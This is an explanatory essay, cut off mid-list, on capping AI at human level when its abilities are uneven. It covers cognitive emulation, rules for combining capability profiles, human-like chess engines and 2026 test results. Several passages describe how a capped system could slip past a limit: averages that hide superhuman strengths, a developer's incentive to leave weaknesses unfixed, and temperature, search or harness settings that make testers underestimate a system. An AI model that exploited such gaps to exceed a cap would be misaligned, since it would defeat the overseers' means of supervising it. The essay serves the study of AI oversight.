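# Capping AI at human level when its abilities are uneven

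## What a human-level cap is, and the three choices it hides

A capability cap is a limit on what an AI system may be able to do. It differs from a limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company may use for training, because the same computing power can produce a weaker or a stronger system. A human-level cap sets the limit at or near human ability. In 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed building systems that stay within human bounds. In November 2026, two leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

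Capping AI at human level requires someone to decide which abilities count, which people to compare it with, and what to do when the comparisons disagree. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than anyone alive but can do almost nothing else, so we can't say whether it is above or below human level without making these choices. Modern AI systems raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

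### Why stop at human ability

The usual argument for a cap is that it keeps AI within people's ability to supervise. People can check the work of someone no more capable than they are, because with enough time they could have done it themselves. They can roughly predict what such a person will do, because they have long experience of how people reason and what mistakes they make. And if the person does something harmful, others can outargue, outmanoeuvre or stop them. All three get harder the more capable an AI is than the people supervising it.

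*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture's proposal for a safer kind of AI, also argues that laws and regulations rest on an unstated assumption that whoever they govern has roughly human abilities. Societies have long experience building systems that work tolerably well under that assumption. Conjecture argued that ordinary law would fail for more capable AI because nobody could ensure that the assumption still held. It claimed that people know the conditions under which human minds behave acceptably, or at least do limited damage, not that humans are safe by nature.

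This reasoning applies to each ability separately. An accountant can audit a system's bookkeeping unless it is far beyond her understanding, and how badly the system writes poetry makes no difference. Weakness in one domain doesn't help people supervise another, except when the system would need the weak ability to do harm. Any rule that lets weaknesses offset strengths therefore needs its own justification.

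### Cognitive emulation: a cap built into the design

Conjecture planned for the cap to come from how a system works. A system that played chess well, for example, should owe its skill to the same things that make people good at the game. An emulation would choose its move through steps that a player would recognise, while a conventional chess engine may find a strong move through a search no player could carry out. Conjecture wanted to reproduce the logic of human thought, not simulate neurons, on any machinery and with no unexplained processes underneath.

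Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing why, which included most of modern machine learning. Builders would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they used it. If they understood the components well enough, they could predict what the whole system could and could not do, and so keep it in the human range. Conjecture's test of success was that replacing the people in any scheme with emulations should neither break the scheme nor drastically change its behaviour.

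The company conceded that this approach was slower. It compared the difference between its approach and the faster one to the difference between the chess computers Deep Blue, which took a great deal of bespoke human work, and AlphaZero, which was in some sense simpler and far stronger. It also conceded that a careless or malicious user could still do great harm with an emulation, and it withheld most technical details for fear of helping competitors.

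Readers who answered *Cognitive Emulation* on the forum LessWrong complained that they could find no concrete research path in it. One thought the plan harder than building advanced AI by ordinary means, since it resembled the hand-designed systems that researchers had tried, without success, before deep learning. Two other objections would apply to any human-level cap:

- Nobody knows the upper limit of human ability. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. The bar moves with the tools people have.
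- Software can run fast and in many copies. A large population of human-level systems, thinking at high speed, could together amount to something well above human level, even if each member passed the test.

One commenter defended the plan by pointing out that engineers could read and edit an emulation's internals, return it to an earlier state and rerun it through thousands of trials, which nobody can do with an employee. That access would give engineers more control, but it would help with an AI at any level of ability, and it does not resolve the worry about copies.

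Conjecture's later *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* described the approach more modestly, as training language models for specific, predictable tasks and building systems component by component. By December 2024 the founder Connor Leahy and his colleague Gabe Alfour had made cognitive emulation the fifth and last phase of a larger programme. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) described "cognitive software" as the automation of whatever one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction risk from superintelligent AI.

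Leahy and Alfour argued in the roadmap that in most engineering, people can build only as much as they understand. AI developers, by contrast, gain new capabilities by adding data and computing power, and may understand the result no better than before. If that is right, developers cannot tell from such a system's design what it can do. Anyone who wants to cap it at human level has to test the finished system and compare the results with people's.

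### Where "jagged" comes from

Such testing produces a capability profile, which lists a system's results domain by domain, before anyone combines them into one number. A profile is jagged when the system performs far above human level in some domains and below it in others.

The word entered the discussion of AI through *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that began circulating as a working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026. They studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff. They compared three groups: one without AI, one with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), and one with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

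One set of 18 tasks, which covered inventing a new product and planning its launch, was within what GPT-4 did well. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reported in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, that consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. For the other arm, the researchers chose a business case that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong, because solving it meant comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The average gap, often quoted as 19%, is 19 percentage points.

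The "frontier" is the border between tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it hurts. It is jagged because tasks that look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the border has moved since. The experiment also measured people working with an AI, so it doesn't show where GPT-4 alone would have ranked among consultants. It still shows that the same tool can greatly help or greatly hurt the same kind of professional, depending on the task.

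Others have broadened the term. The economist Joshua Gans credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence". In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) applies it to unevenness between similar prompts, where a model answers one correctly and then fails on a slightly different wording. For a human-level cap, the unevenness that matters most is between whole domains, measured against people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use the word in that sense in *A Definition of AGI*. They found that the AI systems of the time were narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

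### The three choices

To turn a jagged profile into a verdict of "above" or "below" human level, someone has to settle three things.

**The reference human** is the person or group whose performance sets the bar. It could be the median adult, a working expert, the best person alive or a team. These choices can set very different bars. A good amateur chess player beats nearly every adult but loses nearly every game to a grandmaster. A cap also needs a human baseline, which is the chosen person's or group's measured performance on the same test as the AI, under stated conditions. The conditions can matter as much as the choice of group. A person with an hour and a computer sets a different bar from the same person with five minutes and a pencil.

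**The set of domains** determines which abilities the profile includes. A list drawn from school subjects will miss persuasion and computer hacking, which directly affect whether people could overrule a system. A very long list has the opposite problem, because almost any system will fail somewhere on it.

**The combining rule** turns the profile into a single score or a verdict. An average is the familiar option, but it can hide unevenness, as an example from Gans shows. A bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre spans, which are safe, and 8-metre spans, which sag. The average span is 5 metres, so an engineer who requires an average under 6 would approve the bridge. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still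 spends 80% of the distance on the weaker kind. Gans is concerned with users who run into a model's weak spots, while a regulator worries about its strong spots. In both cases, an average can improve or stay within a limit while the profile remains just as uneven.

Many statements about human-level AI leave these choices unstated, but Hendrycks and colleagues state all of them. Their reference human is a well-educated adult. Their domains are ten areas of cognition taken from a theory of human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the total. They decline to compare AI with the pooled skills of all educated people, calling their subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Someone with a different purpose could reasonably make each choice differently.

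### Two systems with the same average

An invented example shows how much depends on the combining rule. Suppose there are three domains (mathematics, writing and spatial reasoning) and the reference group is all adults. System P is at the 100th percentile in mathematics, which here means better than every adult, at the 90th in writing and at the 5th in spatial reasoning. System Q is at the 65th percentile in all three, and both systems have an average percentile of 65.

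| Rule | Score that counts | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average may be at most 70 | Average: 65 for both | Allowed | Allowed |
| No domain may be above the 99th percentile | Highest: 100 for P, 65 for Q | Stopped | Allowed |
| Ban only systems above everyone in every domain | Lowest: 5 for P, 65 for Q | Allowed | Allowed |

The average rule treats the two systems as equals, although P can do mathematics that no person can match and Q performs like a fairly able adult. If Q rises to the 71st percentile in every domain, the rule stops it, even though more than a quarter of adults still outdo it in each one. P can become a thousand times better at mathematics without raising its average, because percentiles end at 100. But if P reaches the 21st percentile in spatial reasoning, its worst domain, its average passes 70 and the rule stops it. A developer who wanted to stay under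 the limit would therefore have a reason not to fix that weakness.

A limit on the highest score would rule out P, and it fits the supervision argument better because it applies to each ability separately. But it is so broad that it would forbid pocket calculators if arithmetic were one of the domains. It would also allow a system at exactly the 99th percentile in all three domains. If the three abilities were independent, only about one adult in a million would do as well in all three. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but such a system would still outperform nearly everyone.

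The third rule depends only on a system's lowest score, and its wording is close to that of some proposed bans on superintelligence. It does not restrict P, because P's spatial reasoning is poor, and it would still not restrict P if its scores were at the 100th, 100th and 99th percentiles.

The other two choices can reverse these verdicts even if the systems stay the same. If we take spatial reasoning off the list, P averages 95, so the average rule stops it. If we instead keep it and add a fourth domain in which P is at the 5th percentile, P's average drops to 50. If we compare mathematical ability with that of professional mathematicians rather than all adults, Q's 65 in that domain would probably fall very low, and Q could improve a great deal there before any limit applied.

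None of this is a problem for someone who only wants to describe progress. A reporter can usefully write that AI is "about as good as a graduate student", and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately let testers assess their tasks by hand and supplement them with the best evaluations available at the time. But a cap needs a number that a regulator can enforce against a company that disputes it. If two competent testers get averages of 69 and 71 for the same system, the difference doesn't matter for describing progress, but under a limit of 70 the company could continue on the first result and would have to stop on the second.

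## Chess: a human ceiling where a single scale exists

Chess is the easiest place to set a human-level cap because players already agree on how to measure strength. A chess rating combines a player's results in one activity into one number, so anyone can choose a reference human by naming a rating. Two testers checking the rule "no program may play above 1500" would mostly agree on whether a program broke it.

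Programmers have also long tried to limit chess programs to a human level. Computers had clearly overtaken the best human players by 2005, so people who wanted an opponent they could sometimes beat needed weaker programs.

### The Elo rating

Most chess organisations use the rating system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, or a descendant of it. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

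expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Suppose a player rated 1700 meets one rated 1500. The exponent in the Elo formula is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games she should score about 76 points, for example by winning 76 and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant (32, for example) times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the 1500-rated player wins, he gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points. If the favourite wins, she gains only about 8. Ratings therefore move towards values that fit the results.

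These ratings only compare players within one pool. A 1500 rating on Lichess, the free chess website that supplied the games for most of the research below, differs from a 1500 rating from the World Chess Federation, and Lichess keeps separate ratings for fast and slow games. The scale also becomes unreliable far above human level. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, has reached ratings above 4000 on some computer rating lists, while the highest rating any person has reached in the federation's slow games is 2882. Stockfish's developers write that placing it on a human scale is almost impossible, because a person would first have to draw and win a few games against it. This unreliability matters little near a human-level cap, because people and programs of similar strength can play each other.

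### Three ways to make a program play at 1500

One way to limit a strong chess engine is to make some of its moves worse. Stockfish users have been able to request a rating since July 2019, according to the code history in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*. The program converts that rating into a "Skill Level", and at low levels it sometimes plays a worse move than the best one it has found.

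Another method limits how far ahead the engine looks. An engine considers its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. "Depth" is the number of half-moves in this chain, and a lower depth limit makes the engine weaker.

The newest method trains a neural network on games between people to predict the move a person would play. This looks like the most secure basis for a cap, because a network trained only on the games of 1500-rated players seems to have no greater strength to unlock. A weakened engine, by contrast, becomes superhuman again if someone removes its restriction.

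McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their colleagues compared the last two methods in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games between players in the same band. They trained a separate network, called Maia, on 12 million games from each band. Then they took about 500,000 positions per band from other human games and counted how often each program chose the move the person had played. They left out the first ten half-moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left.

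For comparison, they ran Stockfish at depth limits from 1 to 15. They also tested Leela, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself, at eight stages of its training.

| Program | Band it matched best | Moves matched in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on the 1100 band | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on the 1500 band | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on the 1900 band | 1900 | 52.9% |
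| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early in training | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, late in training | 1900 | 46.0% |

Each Maia predicted moves most accurately for players close to the rating band it had learned from, and less accurately for players above or below it. Stockfish, by contrast, matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' at every depth limit. Its strongest version was the best at predicting even weak players' moves, although it played far better than they did. Limiting the search had made Stockfish easier to beat without making its moves more like a weak player's.

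Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* describes depth-limited Stockfish as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added. Human errors turned out to be partly predictable, though the team had thought that weak human play might also be good moves plus random blunders. Maia predicted even absurd errors, such as leaving a queen where the opponent could take it for nothing, more than a quarter of the time.

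### Human-level on average and human-level move by move

A programmer could make a chess engine play its best move most of the time and a random legal move otherwise, adjusting the share of random moves until the engine scores 50% against players rated 1500. The engine would then be correctly rated 1500, but that rating would average over many moves that no 1500-rated player would find and some blunders that no such player would make.

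Players complain about engines like this. In *Engines with limited strength*, a thread on an engine developers' forum, Erik Madsen, who wrote the engine MadChess, said he had tried to avoid making an engine that plays like a top grandmaster and then gives away a piece. A player in another study complained of the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish's level 1 on Lichess. Researchers have measured that level at a rating of about 1550.

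The difference matters if the cap is meant to keep AI within people's ability to supervise. A 1500-rated supervisor could not follow the engine's best moves, even though they have the same rating. If a lot depended on a single move, she would probably face a superhuman opponent. An average within one domain can hide a superhuman strength, just as an average across several domains can.

Maia has the opposite problem. It mostly makes moves that players in its rating band would make, but it gets better results than they do. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reported that every Maia plays above the band it was trained on. The Maia trained on the 1100 band had a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz (games of a few minutes), according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), and Lichess has shown it at 1582 in slow games. By Elo's formula, a player rated 1487 should score about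 90% against one rated 1100.

Anderson and his colleagues explained that playing this Maia is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players. Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely, so it doesn't make mistakes peculiar to one player.

### Better imitators, 2024 to 2026

Later programs predict human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original Maia's nine networks with a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input and was trained on 169 million games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which also learned how long people think and when they resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of human moves on a common test set, compared with 55.9% for the best version of Allie, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. No program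 could come close to 100%, because players of equal strength choose different moves and the same player may choose differently on another day.

Others have built on this work in 2026. *Otter* (2026) uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. For play at 2500 and above, *Matilda* (2026) adds search to Maia-3's predictions. *Nova*'s developer reported 54.6% on games from March 2026, close to Maia-3's 54.8% on the same games. The Maia Chess website describes an engine that can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600.

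Greater accuracy has not produced a secure ceiling. Monroe and his colleagues used the same network design for Maia-3 and for a new version of Leela. The design added over 100 rating points to Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Maia-3 therefore stays at human level only because of its training and the way people run the finished program.

Allie shows how much search can matter. It played 7,483 games on Lichess against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated around 2500, it performed at 2136 when it drew its moves directly from its predictions. The same network performed at 2528 when it also searched ahead, taking longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. All its chess knowledge came from human games, some of them by players rated above 2500, so it had not surpassed the strongest players it learned from. But a tester who examined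 the network without search would have underestimated its strength by almost 400 points.

### Playing above the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained to imitate chess players could outplay all of them. They took human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023 and trained separate networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received only the written moves and result of each game, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish.

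The network trained only on players rated below 1000 reached about 1450, and the one limited to 1300 reached about 1500. By Elo's formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against the best player in the first network's training data. The network limited to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The gains depended on a setting called temperature. For each position, the network gives every possible next move a probability. At temperature 1, the program picks a move at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves, and close to 0 the program always plays the most likely one. The two networks beat their training data only at low temperatures, and the figures above are for a temperature of 0.001.

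An invented example shows why. Two players face the same position, and each finds the right move 40% of the time. The first player's mistake is always a pawn push, and the second's is always a knight retreat. A network trained equally on both learns to give the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%. At temperature 1, it finds the right move 40% of the time, as the players do. At temperature 0.1, it does so about 90% of the time, and near 0, 100%. Each player is usually wrong, but because they make different mistakes, the right move is still the network's most likely choice, and lowering the temperature makes it more likely.

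Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model sampled at temperature 1 does no better in expectation than the best player it imitates. If each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator's expected result is the average of the players' results.

The improvement came from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with a weak player who plays reasonably until one bad blunder. The researchers stressed that they had shown only the removal of errors, not ideas beyond those of a human expert.

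### Why the effect stopped at 1500

Voting removes only the errors that players do not share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In support, they found that people's moves varied least in the games limited to a 1500 rating. They could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

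Another possible explanation is that both of the networks that beat their data ended up near 1500 because that is about as well as small networks can play without seeing the board. The Allie experiments give this some support. In them, the strongest of the original Maias, trained on players in the 1900s, performed at 2138 against opponents rated around 2500. That estimate may be too high, because it rests on lopsided results and weaker players tend to do better in such games than Elo's formula predicts. Still, it is a reason not to assume that imitators stop outplaying their sources above 1500.

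### Whether imitation guarantees a human ceiling

Anyone running the program can change the temperature, so a guarantee that depends on keeping it at 1 may not hold. CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the published code for that engine, lets the user choose both the target rating and the temperature, and a temperature of 0 selects the most likely move every time. A regulator would have to cap the program together with its settings.

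Even a fixed temperature would not be enough to cap a model at human level where people specialise. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up the chess result with a small language model and facts about fictional people and places. They first reproduced the voting effect. When 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

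They also described two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. One is selection, which works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of cryptography questions, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each averages 50% over both subjects. If lawyers wrote 90% of the legal text and cryptographers wrote 90% of the cryptography text, a faithful imitator at temperature 1 would get 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% in both subjects. The proof about temperature 1 does not apply here because the two people are not equally likely to have supplied each answer.

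The other is generalisation, in which the model combines a fact known only to one expert with a fact known only to another to answer a question that neither expert could answer.

Chess gives little scope for selection because everyone plays the same game, but general AI systems learn from people with very different specialities. Imitating human work therefore does not by itself stop a system from surpassing everyone it learned from, or even the best human. Conjecture's plan also required the reasoning behind each move to be human, which Maia does not test.

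Developers who rely on training data to cap a system's ability would still have to test the finished system, with the search and settings its users will have. In chess, a few hundred rated games are enough to show that a program trained on the games of 1100-rated players performs hundreds of points higher. Most other abilities have no shared scale, so developers could not detect the excess as quickly.

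## The uneven abilities of AI systems in 2026

No single score measures a general AI system's overall ability the way a rating measures a chess player's, so researchers have to test each ability separately. The results from 2026 vary widely. AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics but also made mistakes that a careful beginner would catch.

### Mathematics, the highest point

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, according to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?* On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent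 Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen even without an outside force, as Terence Tao reported that month.

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, also appeared in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, one of Anthropic's internal models had found the argument.

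No person had solved these problems, so AI has surpassed every possible reference human on them, even the best mathematician alive. But its results are uneven even within mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Failing on the rest does not put the model below human level if people had not solved those problems either.

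### Tests that people find easy

The clearest weaknesses of AI systems in early 2026 showed up in simple games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan their moves. The games need no language or outside knowledge. When Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, later reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

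By early September, the weakness at unfamiliar games had almost gone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored as high as 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A regulator who had listed unfamiliar games as a safe, subhuman ability in March would have had to revise the list within six months.

Astra's score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. With that software, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With a second version that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. A tester using only the standard version would have greatly underestimated the system.

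The human baseline also changed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and ARC Prize first compared AI with the second-best of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explained that this standard was so strict that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The comparison with Astra instead used the median of only the people who had finished the level. That median is much easier to match than the second-best person, but harder than the median of everyone who tried.

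Other weaknesses involve pictures and physical objects. The research group Epoch AI laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked which step each part first appeared in. Top models scored around 40%, according to the group's *rip classic benchmarks*.

AI can also fail at part of a task that it otherwise does well. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but none could reliably complete the task from a single prompt. Most often, they set up impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn with Black already in check, which is impossible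 because Black may not end a turn in check.

The code had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. Mineault and colleagues argue that a novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would at least check that the application worked. They blame weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work and change course. They expected later models to overcome this particular failure, so the example is better evidence of how AI fails than of what the newest systems cannot do.

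### A profile across eight abilities

Striking successes and failures show only the extremes of a system's abilities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated a full capability profile for each of six systems from Google and OpenAI.

The researchers began with 18 abilities from psychology and wrote a scale for how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 (a very high level). They then gathered about 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate every question on every scale. The models' ratings did not agree for two of the abilities, so the researchers dropped those. Many of the other 16 were hard to tell apart because they tended to appear together in the same questions, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight. After they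 removed faulty questions, 19,535 remained.

Their statistical model treats each question as a set of high-jump bars, one for each ability it needs. A system's margin on a bar is its capability minus the question's demand, both on a logarithmic scale. The model then combines the margins into one:

combined margin = −ln(average of e^(−margin))

This rule gives extra weight to the weakest ability. Suppose a system exceeds a question's language demand by 3 but falls short of its planning demand by 1. The ordinary average of these margins is +1, while this rule gives about −0.33. The model adds a constant and converts the result into a chance of success. With a constant of 0, the chance is 42%. It would be 73% under the ordinary average and 27% if only the weakest ability counted.

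To build a profile, the researchers recorded which questions a system got right and estimated the levels of the eight capabilities that would best explain the pattern. They first tried the method on 20 simulated systems with known profiles, and chose the rule for combining capabilities partly because it recovered those profiles well. They acknowledge that this does not prove that capabilities combine this way in real tasks.

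| Ability | Mean of six systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 6.25 | 5.73 | 2.95 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Language | 4.02 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.07 |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 2.91 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.23 | 2.67 | 2.98 | 3.06 |
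| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 4.25 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| Instrumental reasoning (using actions and objects to reach a goal) | 1.22 | 1.44 | 2.05 | −0.51 |
| Object permanence (tracking things that are out of sight) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.58 |
| Mean of the eight | 3.01 | 3.70 | 2.79 | 2.58 |

Prunty and colleagues concluded that the six profiles showed very similar patterns of strengths and weaknesses at different overall levels. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems. Knowledge, language and social understanding were generally the strongest abilities, and planning and reasoning about objects the weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first mainly because of better planning and control.

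The six systems' strengths and weaknesses are only roughly similar, so a regulator could not safely infer one system's weak points from another's. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall level and by far the weakest factual knowledge, yet it scored highest on object permanence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest on episodic memory.

The study also cannot show where any system reaches human level, because nobody has yet profiled people with the same method. Each ability has its own scale, so a 4 in planning and a 4 in language may not be equally impressive. A system's overall level is meaningful only relative to the other systems in the comparison. The questions were mostly text, and the systems worked without tools, though Prunty and colleagues note that a program that tracks the surroundings could supply the missing object permanence. The six systems tested did not include the strongest ones of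 late 2026.

The researchers matched the profiles to the demands of office and manual work, using a rule for combining abilities that has an adjustable setting. At one extreme only the weakest ability counts, and at the other the strongest dominates. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 17 of 18 work activities over a wide range of settings, so the choice of rule hardly matters to a company picking the best system. A cap is much more sensitive to the rule because it compares one system with a fixed number. If we convert Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight scores back from logarithms and weight them equally, the ordinary average is about 127, the geometric mean (which strong scores raise less) is about 40, and the lowest score is 1.3.

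### Driverless cars: a good average with local failures

Waymo's driverless cars show that ability can be uneven even within a single skill. Fortune reported in November that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. By that measure, the cars drive well above human level.

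On 11 November, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, though it continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions, so these failures would not have appeared in its injury statistics.

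Even if there had been injuries, the average might barely have changed. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, and that a car is 100 times as likely as a human driver to injure someone there. If the car has 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, it still has 82% fewer overall. The average is useful to a passenger who wants to know the risk of a typical ride, but a highway patrol officer can learn very little from it about what the car will do at a roadblock.

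### Why training leaves gaps

Gans offers a mathematical account of such local failures. He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Training gives the model the right answers at scattered points, and it has to estimate the answers between them. Gans assumes that correct answers change irregularly along the line, so the estimates get worse with distance from the nearest known points. In a gap of length L, at a distance d from one end, the expected squared error is d × (L − d) / L. At the midpoint, this error is 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and 2 for a gap of length 8.

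Users can't see where the known points are, so two requests that look alike may be at very different distances from one. Users land in long gaps more often than short ones, as with the long spans of Gans's bridge, so the average error they experience is twice what they would expect from the average gap length.

In Gans's model, making an AI system larger adds known points at random. These points lower the average error but leave the gaps between points just as unequal in proportion. This result depends on the points falling at random. A developer who found the longest gaps and filled them first would make the system more even as well as better.

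*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, by Shu and Wei (2026), looks at the training process instead. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on an objective. Each adjustment improves some abilities more than others, and they calculate what share of the total adjustment goes to each ability. An ability that the objective hardly rewards gets a small share at every step and falls behind.

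Suppose training produces 10 units of improvement, split 70%, 20% and 10% among three abilities. They gain 7, 2 and 1 units. Twice as much training with the same split gives 14, 4 and 2, so the gap between the largest and smallest gains grows from 6 to 12. Developers can change the split by adding objectives that reward the neglected abilities. Improving one ability can also improve another when both rely on the same internal features.

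Shu and Wei present a proof that a persistently uneven push leads to uneven abilities, but the proof holds only if the model responds about equally strongly throughout training. Suppose ability A gets the whole push in the first of two steps and gains 1 unit. In the second step, the model responds twice as strongly, and three quarters of the push goes to ability B. A gains another 0.5 and B gains 1.5, so both finish at 1.5, although A received more of the push overall. Shu and Wei's assumptions allow this case. They propose several experiments to test the theory, such as checking whether an uneven push early in training predicts uneven abilities later.

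Mineault and colleagues attribute this unevenness to the training data. AI systems learn mostly from what people write down, which seldom records how they noticed a mistake or decided to abandon a bad plan. That would explain why a model that can write a chess application does not check it. They also surveyed the tests that developers published with three leading models and found that abilities such as noticing mistakes were under-represented, so the gaps often go unnoticed. They propose training on recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud.

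### Whether the gaps are closing

Many people expect the unevenness to be temporary. One argument is that AI will soon be able to do AI research, and will then fix whatever it is bad at. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, allowed that this might be right but gave several reasons to expect the unevenness to last:

- Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. They have no such signal for business strategy or for arranging a family's summer.
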